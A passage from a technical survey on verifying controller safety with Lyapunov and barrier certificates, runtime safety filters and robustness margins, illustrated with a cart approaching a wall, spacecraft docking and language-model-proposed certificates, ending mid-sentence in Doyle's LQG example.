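- V ≥ 1.00001 at every unsafe state.
- From every state with V ≤ 1 outside the docking zone, one step lowers V by at least 10⁻⁷.

A run that starts with V ≤ 1 can therefore never reach an unsafe state. Because V has a lower bound, it can't fall forever, so the spacecraft must eventually dock. The corresponding barrier function, h = 1 − V, rises at every step until docking. The proof gives no useful deadline for docking, since at a fall of 10⁻⁷ per step, V could take 10 million steps to drop by 1.

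The policy had two layers of 20 neurons and the certificate two layers of 30. The checker was the neural network verifier Marabou, with the optimisation software Gurobi. Marabou needs linear conditions, so a linear over-approximation replaced the curved speed limit, and a square inside the round docking zone replaced the zone itself. The counterexample loop trained the policy and certificate together, with five runs per setting and 12 hours per run.

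The plain method succeeded in only one of 25 runs, which used the smallest of five starting regions. Mandal and colleagues then fixed the value of V by hand in the docking zone and at unsafe states, which left less to learn and fewer conditions to prove. With this change, all five runs succeeded for starting positions within 2 m of the target along each axis, taking 1.9 hours on average. At 3 m, two of five succeeded, and at 4 m none did.

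Chaining certificates together extends the guarantee to starting positions farther from the target. An outer policy steers the spacecraft into the region that the next certificate covers, and the policy for that region takes over. A chain of five certificates covered starts up to 11 m from the target along each axis. Producing the chain took between 5.7 and 9.1 hours in total, counting only the fastest of the five runs at each earlier stage.

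The result proves that the switching controller docks from every state in that starting region without entering the unsafe set. The proof applies to the linear model at the sampled moments. It doesn't cover the policies from the first simulations, because the loop had changed the networks.

### Faster proofs and larger systems

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) builds the check into the training loss. The algorithm passes whole sets of states through the network, rather than single states, and calculates bounds on the output. The sets are zonotopes, which generalise boxes by allowing slanted sides. For the unsafe region, the loss is zero only if the upper bound on h is below zero. The algorithm also covers the boundary h = 0 with many small zonotopes and requires a positive lower bound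 on dh/dt in each. Since the bounds cover every state in a set, a total loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid.

They tested the method ten times on each of 13 systems, none of which contains a learned policy. The systems had two to nine state variables, and every run ended with a proof. Average times ranged from 0.5 to 19 seconds. FOSSIL, a tool that alternates training with an SMT solver, was slower on nine of the systems. On one with eight variables, FOSSIL took 48 seconds, compared with 1 second for the new method, and failed in two of ten runs. But on a two-variable system with exponential terms, FOSSIL took 0.1 seconds and the new method took 19. The new method's success also depends on its settings, and with a single linear layer it never solved that two-variable system.

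Alavi and colleagues can check much larger systems by using monotonicity. In a monotone system, raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. If, in addition, increasing a state's variables can't take it out of the unsafe set, as with "traffic density above a threshold", then a safe system always has a monotone certificate. The checker then needs only two corners of each cell, the top one for the certificate's highest next value and the bottom one for its lowest present value. If the number of cells doesn't depend on the number of variables, the number of simulator queries grows only linearly.

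The cart under its policy is not monotone. A greater distance from the wall makes the policy accelerate less, so a higher p lowers the next v, while a higher v raises the next p. Reversing the sign of either variable still leaves these two effects opposed. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, which would extend the method beyond naturally monotone systems.

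| System | State variables | Mean time to train and prove | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking spacecraft, starts up to 11 m | 4 | 7.7 hours | Mandal and colleagues |
| Linear test system | 8 | 1.0 seconds | Kranzlmüller and colleagues |
| Non-polynomial test system | 9 | 1.1 seconds | Kranzlmüller and colleagues |
| Freeway traffic | 1,000 | 9 minutes | Alavi and colleagues |
| Oscillator network | 13,659 | 13 minutes | Alavi and colleagues |
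| Ribosome flow | 1,000 | 3.9 hours | Alavi and colleagues |

The number of state variables is a poor predictor of how hard a certificate is to check. The spacecraft has only four, but its policy is a general neural network with no monotone structure that would make checking easier.

### Certificates proposed by a language model

A language model can propose a certificate as a formula, since the checker doesn't depend on where a candidate came from. In LLM2Cert, by Cao and colleagues, the model proposes a certificate and, if the system being verified has a free input, a policy. The software tests the candidate on sampled states, then splits the proof into conditions. It sends each condition either to SMT solvers, with a 30-second limit, or to Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. If the solvers can't decide a condition, a language model tries to write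 a Lean proof, using the error messages from failed attempts. Counterexamples and unfinished proofs go back to the proposing model, which gets up to five attempts.

One of their examples has two state variables and a cosine in the dynamics. The model proposed h = 1 − x₁² − x₂² along with a policy. SMT solvers quickly proved that the policy respects the input limits, that h ≥ 0 at all starting states and that h < 0 at all unsafe ones. The last condition was dh/dt > 0 on the circle h = 0, where

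dh/dt = 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (x₁²/5 − 7/5)x₁x₂ + (2/5)(1 + cos x₁)x₂².

The only suitable solver ran out of time. The third attempt at a Lean proof succeeded with a short argument. On the circle, x₁² and x₂² add up to 1 and neither exceeds 1, so the first two terms together are at least 1. The third term is at least −0.7, because x₁x₂ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The cosine term is never negative, so dh/dt is at least 0.3.

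LLM2Cert proved 81 of 105 benchmark problems about stability and safety, compared with 57 using only SMT solvers and 60 using only Lean. The whole run took 2.5 hours. On the 49 problems that FOSSIL also supports, LLM2Cert proved 38, while FOSSIL reported eight proofs, of which five held under the exact conditions. The earlier tools solved two problems that LLM2Cert could not.

These certificates and policies are short formulas, which suit both solvers and Lean. The benchmark therefore doesn't show whether the approach works for a policy that is a large trained network. Only 25 of the 105 problems have five or more state variables.

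### How to read proofs, counterexamples and timeouts

A proof covers only the exact statement given to the checker, including its model, region and network weights. Some tools loosen the certificate's conditions before checking them. Cao and colleagues tested five earlier tools on 51 benchmark problems. The tools reported proofs for 19, but only 11 of these held under the exact conditions. The certificates of Wang and colleagues apply to a model whose parameters the algorithm estimated during training, so an error in those estimates can invalidate the guarantee for the real system.

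A counterexample rules out the candidate certificate, but it doesn't show that the policy is unsafe, and neither does failing to find a certificate. For h = p and the original condition dh/dt ≥ 0, a checker will find the state p = 1 m, v = −1 m/s, although V is only 0.5 there and the cart never hits the wall. Simulating the policy from the counterexample can show whether the state is dangerous. Testing the state against the exact conditions also helps, because an approximation such as the spacecraft's linear speed limit can produce counterexamples that the real requirement allows.

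A timeout neither proves nor refutes a certificate, and more time often doesn't help. Cao and colleagues ran SMT solvers alone on the 81 certificates that LLM2Cert had already proved valid. The solvers confirmed 58 with 30 seconds per condition and 59 with 900 seconds, leaving 22 undecided. All 22 have a cosine or another non-polynomial term. For such systems, switching to a different checker or a simpler certificate is likely to help more than a longer run.

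## Correcting unsafe actions at run time

If no checker can certify a policy, engineers can instead correct its actions while it runs. A safety filter between the policy and the motor tests each proposed action against a barrier condition. If the action fails, the filter replaces it with the nearest action that passes. The safety proof depends on the filter rather than the policy, so training the policy further doesn't invalidate the proof.

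### The filter as an optimisation problem

With the input still free, many systems have dynamics of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. Here f describes how the state moves when the input is zero, and g describes the effect of the input. The function h is a control barrier function if, at every state in its domain, some permitted action u gives

∇h · f(x) + ∇h · g(x)u ≥ −α(h).

The left-hand side is dh/dt. Ames and colleagues prove that any locally Lipschitz policy that satisfies this condition everywhere keeps the system in the set h ≥ 0 if the gradient of h is nonzero on the boundary.

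At a known state, everything except u is a number, so the condition becomes a linear inequality a · u ≥ b. The filter solves

minimise |u − u_policy|² subject to a · u ≥ b and u permitted.

This is a quadratic program, which software can usually solve fast enough to run the filter at every control step. With a single inequality and no limits on the action, the solution is a short formula, as Alyaseen, Atanasov and Cortés explain in *Continuity and Boundedness of Minimum-Norm CBF-Safe Controllers*. If the policy's action satisfies the inequality, the filter keeps it. Otherwise, the filter adds a(b − a · u_policy)/|a|² to the action, which is the smallest change that makes the two sides equal.

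### Why the distance to the wall is not enough

For the cart, the obvious choice h = p fails because dp/dt = v does not contain the acceleration. Whether v ≥ −λp holds depends only on the current state, so the filter cannot enforce it by changing the motor command. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (Xiao and Belta, 2019) describes the same problem for a car that must keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. The acceleration first appears in the second derivative of the distance, so the distance has relative degree two.

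Their solution is to apply the barrier condition twice. Let

ψ = dp/dt + κp = v + κp,

where κ is a positive constant, the barrier gain. As long as ψ ≥ 0, the distance satisfies dp/dt ≥ −κp and cannot become negative. To keep ψ from becoming negative, the filter requires dψ/dt ≥ −κψ, which gives

u + κv ≥ −κ(v + κp), or u ≥ −2κv − κ²p.

The guarantee holds only if the cart starts with both p ≥ 0 and v ≥ −κp. With κ = 1, the filter requires u ≥ −2v − p. The policy's formula gives 1 − 2v − p, which is always 1 m/s² more, so the filter never changes an action within the motor's limit. The cart that starts at 0.5 m and −2 m/s fails the second condition, with ψ = −1.5, and hits the wall despite the filter.

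A gain of at least 4 would bring this start into the claimed set. Xiao and Belta say that the functions in the barrier condition can usually be chosen so that the set includes a given start, except in extreme cases such as a system already at the boundary and moving outwards. But a higher gain also permits faster approaches to the boundary, which the motor may be unable to stop.

### Candidate and valid functions

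The table applies the second-order condition to three states, with the motor limited to 5 m/s² in either direction.

| State | Gain κ | Required action | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2 m, v = −2 m/s | 1 | u ≥ 2 | 0.40 m |
| p = 2 m, v = −5 m/s | 1 | u ≥ 8 | 2.50 m |
| p = 2 m, v = −4.6 m/s | 8 | u ≥ −54.4 | 2.12 m |

At −2 m/s, the cart's own policy outputs 3 m/s², and the filter does not change it. A policy that lets the cart coast would output 0, which the filter would raise to 2 m/s². At −5 m/s, no permitted action satisfies the condition, so the optimisation problem has no solution. The cart cannot stop in time from this state, but in other states the formula itself may be the reason that no solution exists.

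At −4.6 m/s with κ = 8, every permitted action passes, including full acceleration towards the wall. The state also lies in the claimed set, since v + 8p is 11.4. But the cart needs 2.12 m to stop and has only 2 m, so it is certain to hit the wall.

This filter can also let a cart crash when earlier braking would have stopped it. A cart 3 m from the wall at −4.6 m/s could stop with 0.88 m to spare. If the policy lets it coast, the filter with κ = 8 first brakes 1.15 m from the wall, where the cart needs 2.1 m to stop. The required braking soon exceeds 5 m/s², and even with full braking from then on, the cart hits the wall at about 3.2 m/s.

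Kim calls any differentiable function a "candidate" if its claimed safe set contains no state that currently violates the requirement. A valid function must also leave at least one permitted action at every state in that set. If designers assume validity without checking it, the safety theorem reduces to the tautology that the system is safe if some controller keeps it safe.

For the cart, a low enough gain κ gives a valid condition. In the claimed set, an approaching cart has p ≥ |v|/κ, so the required acceleration is at most κ|v|. With κ = 1, the motor can always deliver it as long as the cart never approaches faster than 5 m/s. However, this condition is more cautious than necessary, since it limits the approach speed at 2 m to 2 m/s, although the cart could stop from almost 4.5 m/s.

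Ames and colleagues describe a less restrictive construction, which starts from a fallback manoeuvre such as emergency braking. They use the safety value under this manoeuvre as h. For full braking, that is W = p − v²/10. While the cart approaches the wall,

dW/dt = v(1 − u/5),

which is zero under full braking. At every state with W ≥ 0, full braking therefore satisfies the condition. With α(W) = W, the filter requires only 1 m/s² at 2 m and −2 m/s, half as much as before. At −4.6 m/s, W is −0.12 m, so the claimed set correctly excludes that state. Without such a formula, computing h and its gradient by simulation becomes expensive as the number of state variables grows.

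Even a valid function can require abrupt actions. A cart that brakes as late as possible must brake at 5 m/s² until it stops at the wall, and then needs no braking. The theorem assumes a locally Lipschitz policy, which rules out such jumps. Alyaseen and colleagues study a system that has the cart's equations of motion, but whose position and velocity must stay inside a circle. The smallest safe input jumps at two points of the circle but stays bounded. If they scale the effect of the input by the square of the velocity, the required input grows without limit near the same points, and no bounded controller can keep the system safe. They prove that such jumps on the boundary depend only on the safe set, so choosing another h or α for the same set cannot remove them.

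### Tests with and without inertia

Kim tested second-order conditions on a simulated robot that moves in a plane, with accelerations of up to 5 m/s² and a control step of 0.01 seconds. Each trial had ten round obstacles placed at random in a square 10 m wide. Kim ran 100 trials for each combination of barrier gain and speed limit.

For comparison, a naive version required only that the robot's predicted position two steps ahead be free of obstacles. It collided in 87% to 93% of trials, depending on the speed limit. At 1 m/s, a robot covers 2 cm in two steps but needs 10 cm to stop, so the constraint takes effect far too late. With the second-order condition, the collision rates were:

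| Barrier gain | Limit 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 3 m/s | 4 m/s | 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 31% | 33% | 32% | 30% |
| 4 | 17% | 68% | 68% | 63% | 60% |
| 5 | 50% | 80% | 82% | 77% | 74% |

At gains of 3 and above, the optimisation problem also had no solution in up to 8% of trials.

A collision shows that the filter is invalid under the tested conditions. Zero collisions in 100 trials is much weaker evidence, since the true collision rate could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence. Even a true rate of zero would not prove the function valid, because random trials may never reach the states where it fails. With a gain of 2, for example, the cart's function fails at 2 m and −4 m/s. This state is in the claimed set, but the condition requires an acceleration of 8 m/s² there.

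The cart's rule that κ times the speed must not exceed 5 m/s² doesn't apply to these tests. The rule would allow a gain of κ = 5 at 1 m/s, but half of the trials with those settings ended in a collision. A robot among ten round obstacles has to satisfy several conditions at once, and each changes with the robot's direction of travel.

Kim also tested two systems without inertia: a point robot whose action is its velocity, and an arm with three joints controlled in the same way. Neither collided in any trial, whatever the gain, even with the naive constraint. Such a robot stops at once when its action is zero, so if it is clear of fixed obstacles, it can stay clear. Success on a velocity-controlled robot is therefore little evidence that a method will work on a car or a drone. Stopping may not prevent a collision when obstacles move, and in Kim's crowd simulation the filtered robot still hit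 some of them.

### Between control updates

Like the policy, a filter usually acts only at fixed moments. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, point out that satisfying a continuous-time condition at those moments is not sufficient for safety. The cart provides an example. Suppose its policy always proposes full acceleration towards the wall, the filter uses κ = 1, and the action changes once a second. From rest at 2 m, the run is:

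| Time | Position | Velocity | Filtered action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2 m | 0 m/s | −2 m/s² |
| 1 s | 1 m | −2 m/s | 3 m/s² |
| 2 s | 0.5 m | 1 m/s | −2.5 m/s² |
| 3 s | 0.25 m | −1.5 m/s | 2.75 m/s² |

Every action is within the motor's limit and satisfies the condition at the moment the filter chooses it, but the cart still hits the wall at 0.9 m/s after 3.2 seconds. With updates every 0.1 seconds, the cart never reaches the wall from this start.

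Breeden and colleagues restore the guarantee by requiring some extra slack at each update. Let T be the time between updates, and suppose that dh/dt can fall at a rate of at most η while the action is held. The filter then requires

dh/dt ≥ −(γ/T)h + ½ηT, with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

At a time τ after the update, h is at least

h + τ(dh/dt) − ½ητ² ≥ (1 − γτ/T)h + ½ητ(T − τ).

Neither term on the right can be negative for τ between 0 and T, so h stays nonnegative between updates as well.

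For the cart with κ = 1, this condition applies to ψ = v + p. While the action is held, dψ/dt changes at the rate u, which is never below −5, so η = 5. With updates every 0.1 seconds and γ = 0.1, the filter requires

u ≥ −2v − p + 0.25.

Breeden and colleagues call the extra 0.25 m/s² the "controller margin". Their "physical margin" is the strip of the safe set that this requirement can make inaccessible. Here the cart can no longer rest within 25 cm of the wall, because the filter would make it move away. With one update a second and γ = 1, the extra braking rises to 2.5 m/s² and the distance to 2.5 m. They prove that an earlier, more cautious type of correction, based on Lipschitz constants, needs at least twice the controller margin.

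Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, build a similar correction into conditions of any relative degree. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) instead compares h at the end of the interval with its present value and adds an allowance for what happens in between. Designers then don't need to know the relative degree, because the cart's acceleration affects even its position by the end of the interval. But full braking changes the position by only 2.5 cm in 0.1 seconds, so they still have to show that a suitable action always exists.

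### When the filter's model is learned

In reinforcement learning, the dynamics are often unknown, so the filter must predict h with a learned model. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, use a model that adds variables to the state so that the dynamics become approximately linear. They tighten each barrier condition by a margin for the model's error. They also add a slack variable, which lets the filter violate a condition, at a large penalty, when no permitted action satisfies it. The filter therefore always returns an action, but the guarantee holds at a step only if the slack is zero and the model's error stays within the margin.

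The margin was set to cover 95% of errors under the policy that collected the data. On policies trained for one three-dimensional quadrotor task, median coverage fell to 31%. The collecting policy had added so little random variation to its actions that the state almost entirely determined them. The fit therefore could not separate the motors' effects from the state's, and its estimate for one of the four motors even had the wrong sign. Collecting new data with much more random variation in the actions raised median coverage to between 88% and 96% on the quadrotor tasks.

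The filter also enforces only the requirements that engineers build into it. When Kushwaha and Biron used the SAC algorithm on two three-dimensional quadrotor tasks, no episode under normal conditions violated a limit that the filter enforced. But the quadrotor exceeded other limits, on velocity, angle or rotation rate, in 6.3% of steps on one task and 12.6% on the other.

### Training with the filter switched on

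A policy trained without a filter may keep proposing actions that the filter rejects, and the system can then chatter between the policy's actions and the filter's corrections. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) found that policies trained with the filter on performed better in simulations and flights with a small drone.

In principle, the filter need not lower the best return a safe policy can achieve. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a perfect filter, which changes an action only if it could lead out of the largest controlled invariant set. Such a filter leaves every safe action available and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one, so the best filtered policy earns the same return as the best safe policy. Training must start inside the safe set, and the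 same filter must stay on after training.

The cart's filter with κ = 1 is not perfect in this sense. If the reward favoured speed, the policy could never learn to approach at 4 m/s from 2 m away, although the cart could still stop.

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on two tasks with a simulated car. The first filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and accepted the action only if the car could come to a safe stop. It allowed no violations during training in any of the five runs per task. The second filter used a learned safety value and allowed some violations, but fewer than the two comparison methods, which had no filter. With either filter, the final return matched or exceeded that of the comparison methods.

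The theorem assumes that the learning algorithm converges, and the filter can interfere with convergence. At 2 m and −2 m/s, the cart's filter with κ = 1 turns every proposal from −5 to 2 m/s², which is 70% of the motor's range, into the same action, 2 m/s². *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) calls this "action aliasing". Many algorithms train a critic, a second network that predicts the return of each action, and adjust the policy in the direction that raises the prediction. An exact critic would predict the same return for every proposal from −5 to 2 m/s², because the filter turns them all into the same action. A policy that proposes −5 m/s² would then get no signal to change, even if 4 m/s² were the best action.

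The filter's effect on learning depends on whether the algorithm treats it as part of the environment or part of the policy. If it is part of the environment, the critic becomes flat, but errors in its predictions may leave enough slope for learning to continue. If it is part of the policy, the algorithm has to differentiate through the filter. Small changes in a rejected proposal don't change the filtered action, so the gradient through the filter is exactly zero there. For deterministic policies, Markgraf and colleagues found that the environment version usually achieved higher reward and that several runs of the policy version failed to converge.

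In a CartPole experiment by Kushwaha and Biron, even the environment version failed to learn the task in 4 of 10 training runs, with returns of 8 to 32 compared with about 136 in the others. In one failed run, the filter mapped 55% of the action range to a single action, and the critic's predictions varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a successful run.

Penalizing corrections restores the missing signal. The algorithm subtracts w|u_policy − u_filtered|² from the reward, so for the cart a proposal of −5 lowers the reward by 49w and a proposal of 1 lowers it by w. With a suitable weight, all four stalled CartPole runs recovered and had no violations, but one recovered only partly with a higher weight. Markgraf and colleagues also found that the penalty usually helps, although large weights sometimes reduced the return considerably. With similar corrections,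 the policy version performed at least as well as the environment version.

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) addresses aliasing differently. It aims to make the filter unnecessary by training the policy to imitate the filtered actions, giving more weight to those with better results. An ideal imitator would satisfy every constraint it can sense, but a trained network only approximates the filtered actions, so it would need its own safety proof to run without the filter.

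## Measuring tolerance to disturbance, gain error and delay

The cart's guarantees so far assume that it moves exactly as its equations predict. In practice, the floor may slope, a worn motor may deliver less acceleration than the policy commands, and sensor readings may arrive late. A certificate can often tolerate some error of each kind. The largest error it tolerates is a margin in physical units: metres per second squared for a disturbance such as a slope, a factor for the motor's strength, and seconds for a delay.

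### How hard a push the certificate covers

Let d be an unwanted acceleration. The closed loop becomes

de/dt = v,  dv/dt = −e − 2v + d,

and the cart's Lyapunov function V = e² + 0.5(e + v)² changes at the rate

dV/dt = −(e² + v²) + (e + v)d.

The first term pulls the state towards the target, and the second can push it away. To compare them, let R = √(e² + v²).

1. The sum |e + v| is at most √2 · R, so dV/dt ≤ −R(R − √2|d|). V therefore cannot rise where R ≥ √2|d|.
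2. V is never more than 1.71R², so R is at least 0.765 wherever V = 1.
3. If |d| is below 0.765/√2 = 0.541, V falls everywhere on the boundary V = 1, and no run can leave the set.

The set V ≤ 1 therefore stays forward invariant for any disturbance of up to 0.54 m/s², even one that varies over time in the worst possible way. This is about the acceleration that gravity gives a cart on a 3-degree slope. However, the cart no longer settles at its target. Under a constant push of 0.5 m/s² towards the wall, it comes to rest 0.5 m from the wall instead of 1 m.

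This bound is conservative. Computing the exact minimum on the boundary, instead of using the two inequalities, raises it to 0.56 m/s². The worst disturbance for this loop is a constant push towards the wall. Solving the equations of motion shows that no cart starting with V ≤ 1 reaches the wall, even with a push of up to 0.97 m/s². Some of these runs leave the set V ≤ 1 without reaching the wall, so the certificate does not cover them.

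### When the disturbance exceeds the bound

Input-to-state safety bounds how far larger disturbances can push a system outside a set. Lyu and colleagues call a system input-to-state safe on a set if, whenever it starts in the set, its distance from the set never exceeds ρ(D). Here D is the largest disturbance so far, and ρ is a continuous, strictly increasing and unbounded function with ρ(0) = 0. A small disturbance can therefore cause only a small violation.

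The matching barrier condition has an extra term:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h) − η(|d|),

where η is a function of the same kind as ρ. If α(h) = λh, then h cannot fall below −η(D)/λ, because at that value the right-hand side is at least zero. With η(D) = 0.1 and λ = 2 per second, h stays at or above −0.05.

For the cart, steps 1 and 2 show that the set V ≤ 3.41D² is forward invariant when D is between 0.54 and 0.9. The upper bound on D keeps the motor within its limit. At D = 0.7, the set includes states with V up to 1.67, and the lowest position among them is 0.29 m beyond the wall. The certificate therefore can't prove that the cart stays clear of the wall at this disturbance, although the real cart would.

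*Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Freire, Jafarpour and Nicotra, 2026) contrasts input-to-state safety with designs that allow no violation under any disturbance up to a stated size. It notes that input-to-state safety is usually less restrictive, but that a small violation may be unacceptable in a safety-critical system. For example, if a cart must stop before a wall, a one-centimetre violation is a collision.

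### Keeping room for the worst disturbance

Freire and colleagues take the stricter approach. They start with a controller that can steer the system to any of several resting points, and call the chosen one the reference. A dynamic safety margin measures how close the system would come to violating a constraint if the reference stayed fixed and this controller kept running. The robust version is the same measure under the worst disturbance up to a given size D.

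Suppose the cart's reference is r metres from the wall, so its policy becomes u = −(p − r) − 2v. The lowest value of V at the wall is then r². One of their two constructions uses a Lyapunov function and requires

V ≤ r² and r² ≥ 3.41D².

The first condition keeps the state inside a set that does not cross the wall. The second makes the set large enough that the disturbance can't push the state out. Their general formula for linear systems gives exactly the 3.41 derived above, so the reference must be at least 1.85D from the wall.

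The other construction predicts the path without disturbances and surrounds it with a tube that contains every disturbed path. The tube widens as disturbances accumulate, but only up to a limit, because the controller keeps pulling the paths together. With the same V, the cart's tube eventually extends 2.41D to each side, so the reference must be at least that far from the wall.

| Method | Distance from the wall needed at D = 0.5 m/s² |
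|---|---|
| Exact solution, starting at rest at the reference | 0.50 m |
| Lyapunov function | 0.92 m |
| Tube around the predicted path | 1.21 m |

Freire and colleagues prove that a robust dynamic safety margin is a control barrier function for a larger system whose state includes the reference. Their safety filter can therefore change both the motor command and the reference. As long as the margin is nonnegative, the filter is always permitted to keep the reference where it is and use the original controller. The cart's second-order filter had no such fallback and could reach states where no action was permitted.

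One simulation used the cart's equations of motion with a position limit of 0.8 m, disturbances of up to 2 m/s² and a controller that aimed for 1 m, beyond the limit. A filter that ignored disturbances slightly exceeded the constraints and sometimes had no solution unless it relaxed them. Both robust filters met every constraint. The tube version approached the limit faster but settled farther from it, which the paper attributes to the shape of the tube. In a second simulation, a pendulum had to stay within 12 degrees of upright. The filter without robustness failed after about 6.5 seconds, while both robust versions kept the pendulum within bounds. The robust guarantee comes from the proof and depends on a known model and a correct value of D. The two simulations mainly show how much the extra caution reduces performance.

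### Gain, phase and delay margins

A weak motor causes a different kind of error from a push. It multiplies the control signal, so the error grows with the command. Control engineers have long measured tolerance to such errors with three margins for stability:

- The gain margin is the range of factors k for which the loop stays stable when ku replaces u.
- The phase margin is the largest shift in the timing of an oscillation, measured as an angle, that the loop tolerates at every frequency.
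- The delay margin is the longest delay that the loop tolerates.

To calculate them, engineers follow a sine wave once around the loop. For the cart, a wave in the acceleration produces waves in the velocity and position, from which the policy computes a new acceleration. The loop transfer function

L(s) = (2s + 1)/s²

describes the result, apart from the minus sign in the policy. At frequency ω, the size of L(jω) is the factor by which the wave has grown or shrunk, and its angle is the shift in timing. If L(jω) = −1, the wave returns unchanged and the oscillation never dies out. The margins measure how much error it takes to reach that point.

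With a gain factor k, the position error obeys

d²e/dt² + 2k(de/dt) + ke = 0.

Both coefficients are positive for every k > 0, so every positive gain is stable.

The phase margin is measured at the frequency where the wave returns at its original size. There, √(1 + 4ω²) = ω², which gives ω of about 2.06 radians per second. The angle of L at this frequency is −104°, so the phase margin is the further 76° of lag, or 1.33 radians, that would bring the angle to −180° and make L equal to −1. A delay of T seconds shifts a wave by ωT radians, so the delay margin is 1.33/2.06 = 0.65 seconds.

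### Stable loops that hit the wall

By these measures, the cart's loop is very robust. But the wall does not appear anywhere in the calculation. Suppose the cart starts at rest 5 m from the wall and its motor delivers only a tenth of the commanded acceleration. The gain of 0.1 is well within the gain margin, and the position error is

e(t) = 4e^(−0.1t) [cos(0.3t) + ⅓ sin(0.3t)].

The oscillation dies out, as stability requires, but its first swing goes too far. In the equations, the cart turns round at p ≈ −0.40, but the real cart hits the wall at 0.37 m/s after 8.2 seconds. At full motor strength, it would have stayed at least 1 m from the wall.

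The certificate V ≤ 1 has a gain margin for safety as well. With a factor k,

dV/dt = −[ke² − 3(1 − k)ev + (2k − 1)v²].

The bracket is never negative if 4k(2k − 1) ≥ 9(1 − k)², which holds for k from 0.68 to 13.3. The result still holds when the motor limits commands to 5 m/s². The original command never exceeds 3 m/s² in this set, so a scaled command cut to 5 m/s² is still at least 5/3 of the original.

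| Guarantee | Gains for which it holds |
|---|---|
| The linear loop is stable | Every positive gain |
| No collision from 5 m, at rest | About 0.17 and above |
| No collision from 0.5 m, at −1 m/s | Just over 0.50 and above |
| The set V ≤ 1 is forward invariant | 0.68 to 13.3 |

The stability margin is the same for every start, whereas the safety margin depends on how much room the cart has and how fast it is moving. This is also true of the margins for delay. Suppose the cart starts at 0.5 m and −1 m/s, and the motor idles until the first command arrives. The cart coasts during the delay and then needs another 0.19 m to stop. Any delay over about 0.31 seconds therefore causes a collision, even though the delay margin for stability is more than twice as long.

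### Gain errors in a safety filter

A gain error, such as one caused by a weak motor, scales the command after the safety filter has corrected the policy's action, so the filter may not compensate for it. Lyu and colleagues therefore asked which gains k preserve safety when the policy's action and the correction are both multiplied by k.

Tolerance to gain error depends on how h changes at the boundary h = 0. Suppose that with zero input h would fall there at a rate of 1, and that the policy's action adds another 1 to that rate. The ordinary filter adds a correction that contributes +2 to the rate of change of h, just enough to hold h constant. The filtered command, which combines the policy's action and the correction, then contributes +1. At half gain it contributes only +0.5, so h falls at a rate of 0.5 and the state leaves the safe set.

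Lyu and colleagues also study a filter that applies twice the ordinary correction. This filter is optimal for a cost function that rewards safety and penalises departures from the policy's action. In the example, its correction is +4 and the filtered command is +3. At half gain, the command becomes +1.5, so h rises at a rate of 0.5 and the system stays safe.

Doubling doesn't help if the policy's own action is worth +1. No correction is then necessary, and twice nothing is still nothing. At half gain, h again falls at a rate of 0.5. The full results are:

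| Zero input at the boundary | Policy's action at the boundary | Ordinary filter | Doubled correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers h | Lowers h | 1 and above | ½ and above |
| Lowers h | Raises h | 1 and above | 1 and above |
| Raises h | Lowers h | ½ to 1 | ½ to 1 |

Each row requires the stated effects along the entire boundary. The limits at 1 cannot be relaxed in general, because any loss of gain destroys safety in one example and any increase does in another. The value ½ in the last row is less strict. The example for that case stays safe at every gain from 0 to 1 because the system moves inwards when nothing acts on it.

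The cart's filter with κ = 1 belongs in the first row if the policy always proposes full acceleration towards the wall. From rest at 2 m, the cart approaches the wall under the ordinary filter but never reaches it. At half gain, it hits the wall after 4.7 seconds at 0.13 m/s. With the doubled correction, the command becomes 5 − 4v − 2p, and the cart settles safely 2.5 m from the wall at full or half gain, but can no longer use the remaining distance.

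Lyu and colleagues enlarge the correction further to get a gain margin of ½ and above in every case. If the motion without input or the policy's action already helps safety, the new filter adds that amount to the correction before doubling it. For a policy action worth +1, the filtered command is then worth +3, and half of that still exceeds the fall of 1. With a similar design, input-to-state safety also holds for gains of ½ and above. The state also returns to the safe set from anywhere outside it, whereas under the earlier design a large enough disturbance can push the state so far out that it never returns.

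They describe the drawback as greater control effort, but in one of their own examples the filter also makes the system unstable. The system is dx/dt = −11.1x − 1 + u, the requirement is x ≥ 0, and the original controller u = 10.1x + 1 brings x towards zero. The new filter triples the command to 30.3x + 3. The closed loop becomes dx/dt = 19.2x + 2, so x grows without limit. The system stays safe for every gain from ½ upwards, but it no longer brings x towards zero. The theory also assumes unlimited input, and a real motor may not be able to deliver three times the original command.

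### Optimal controllers with no guaranteed margin

Linear-quadratic regulators are an important class of optimal controllers that tolerate small errors. A linear-quadratic regulator minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort for a linear system, using exact measurements of the whole state. With a single input, it always tolerates gains from ½ upwards and phase shifts of up to 60°. The cart's policy is such a regulator when the motor's limit has no effect, because it then minimises the integral of e² + 2v² + u².

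The guarantee no longer holds when the controller has to estimate the state from noisy sensors. The optimal design then combines the same regulator with a Kalman filter, which gives the best estimate of the state for the assumed noise. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that this combination has no guaranteed margins.

Doyle's proof is an example with two state variables, of which the sensor measures only one:

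dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w,  dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w,  y = x₁ + noise.

Here w is random noise acting on the system. The designer chooses a weight q for the squared error, and the noise w has intensity s. The optimal controller depends on two numbers,

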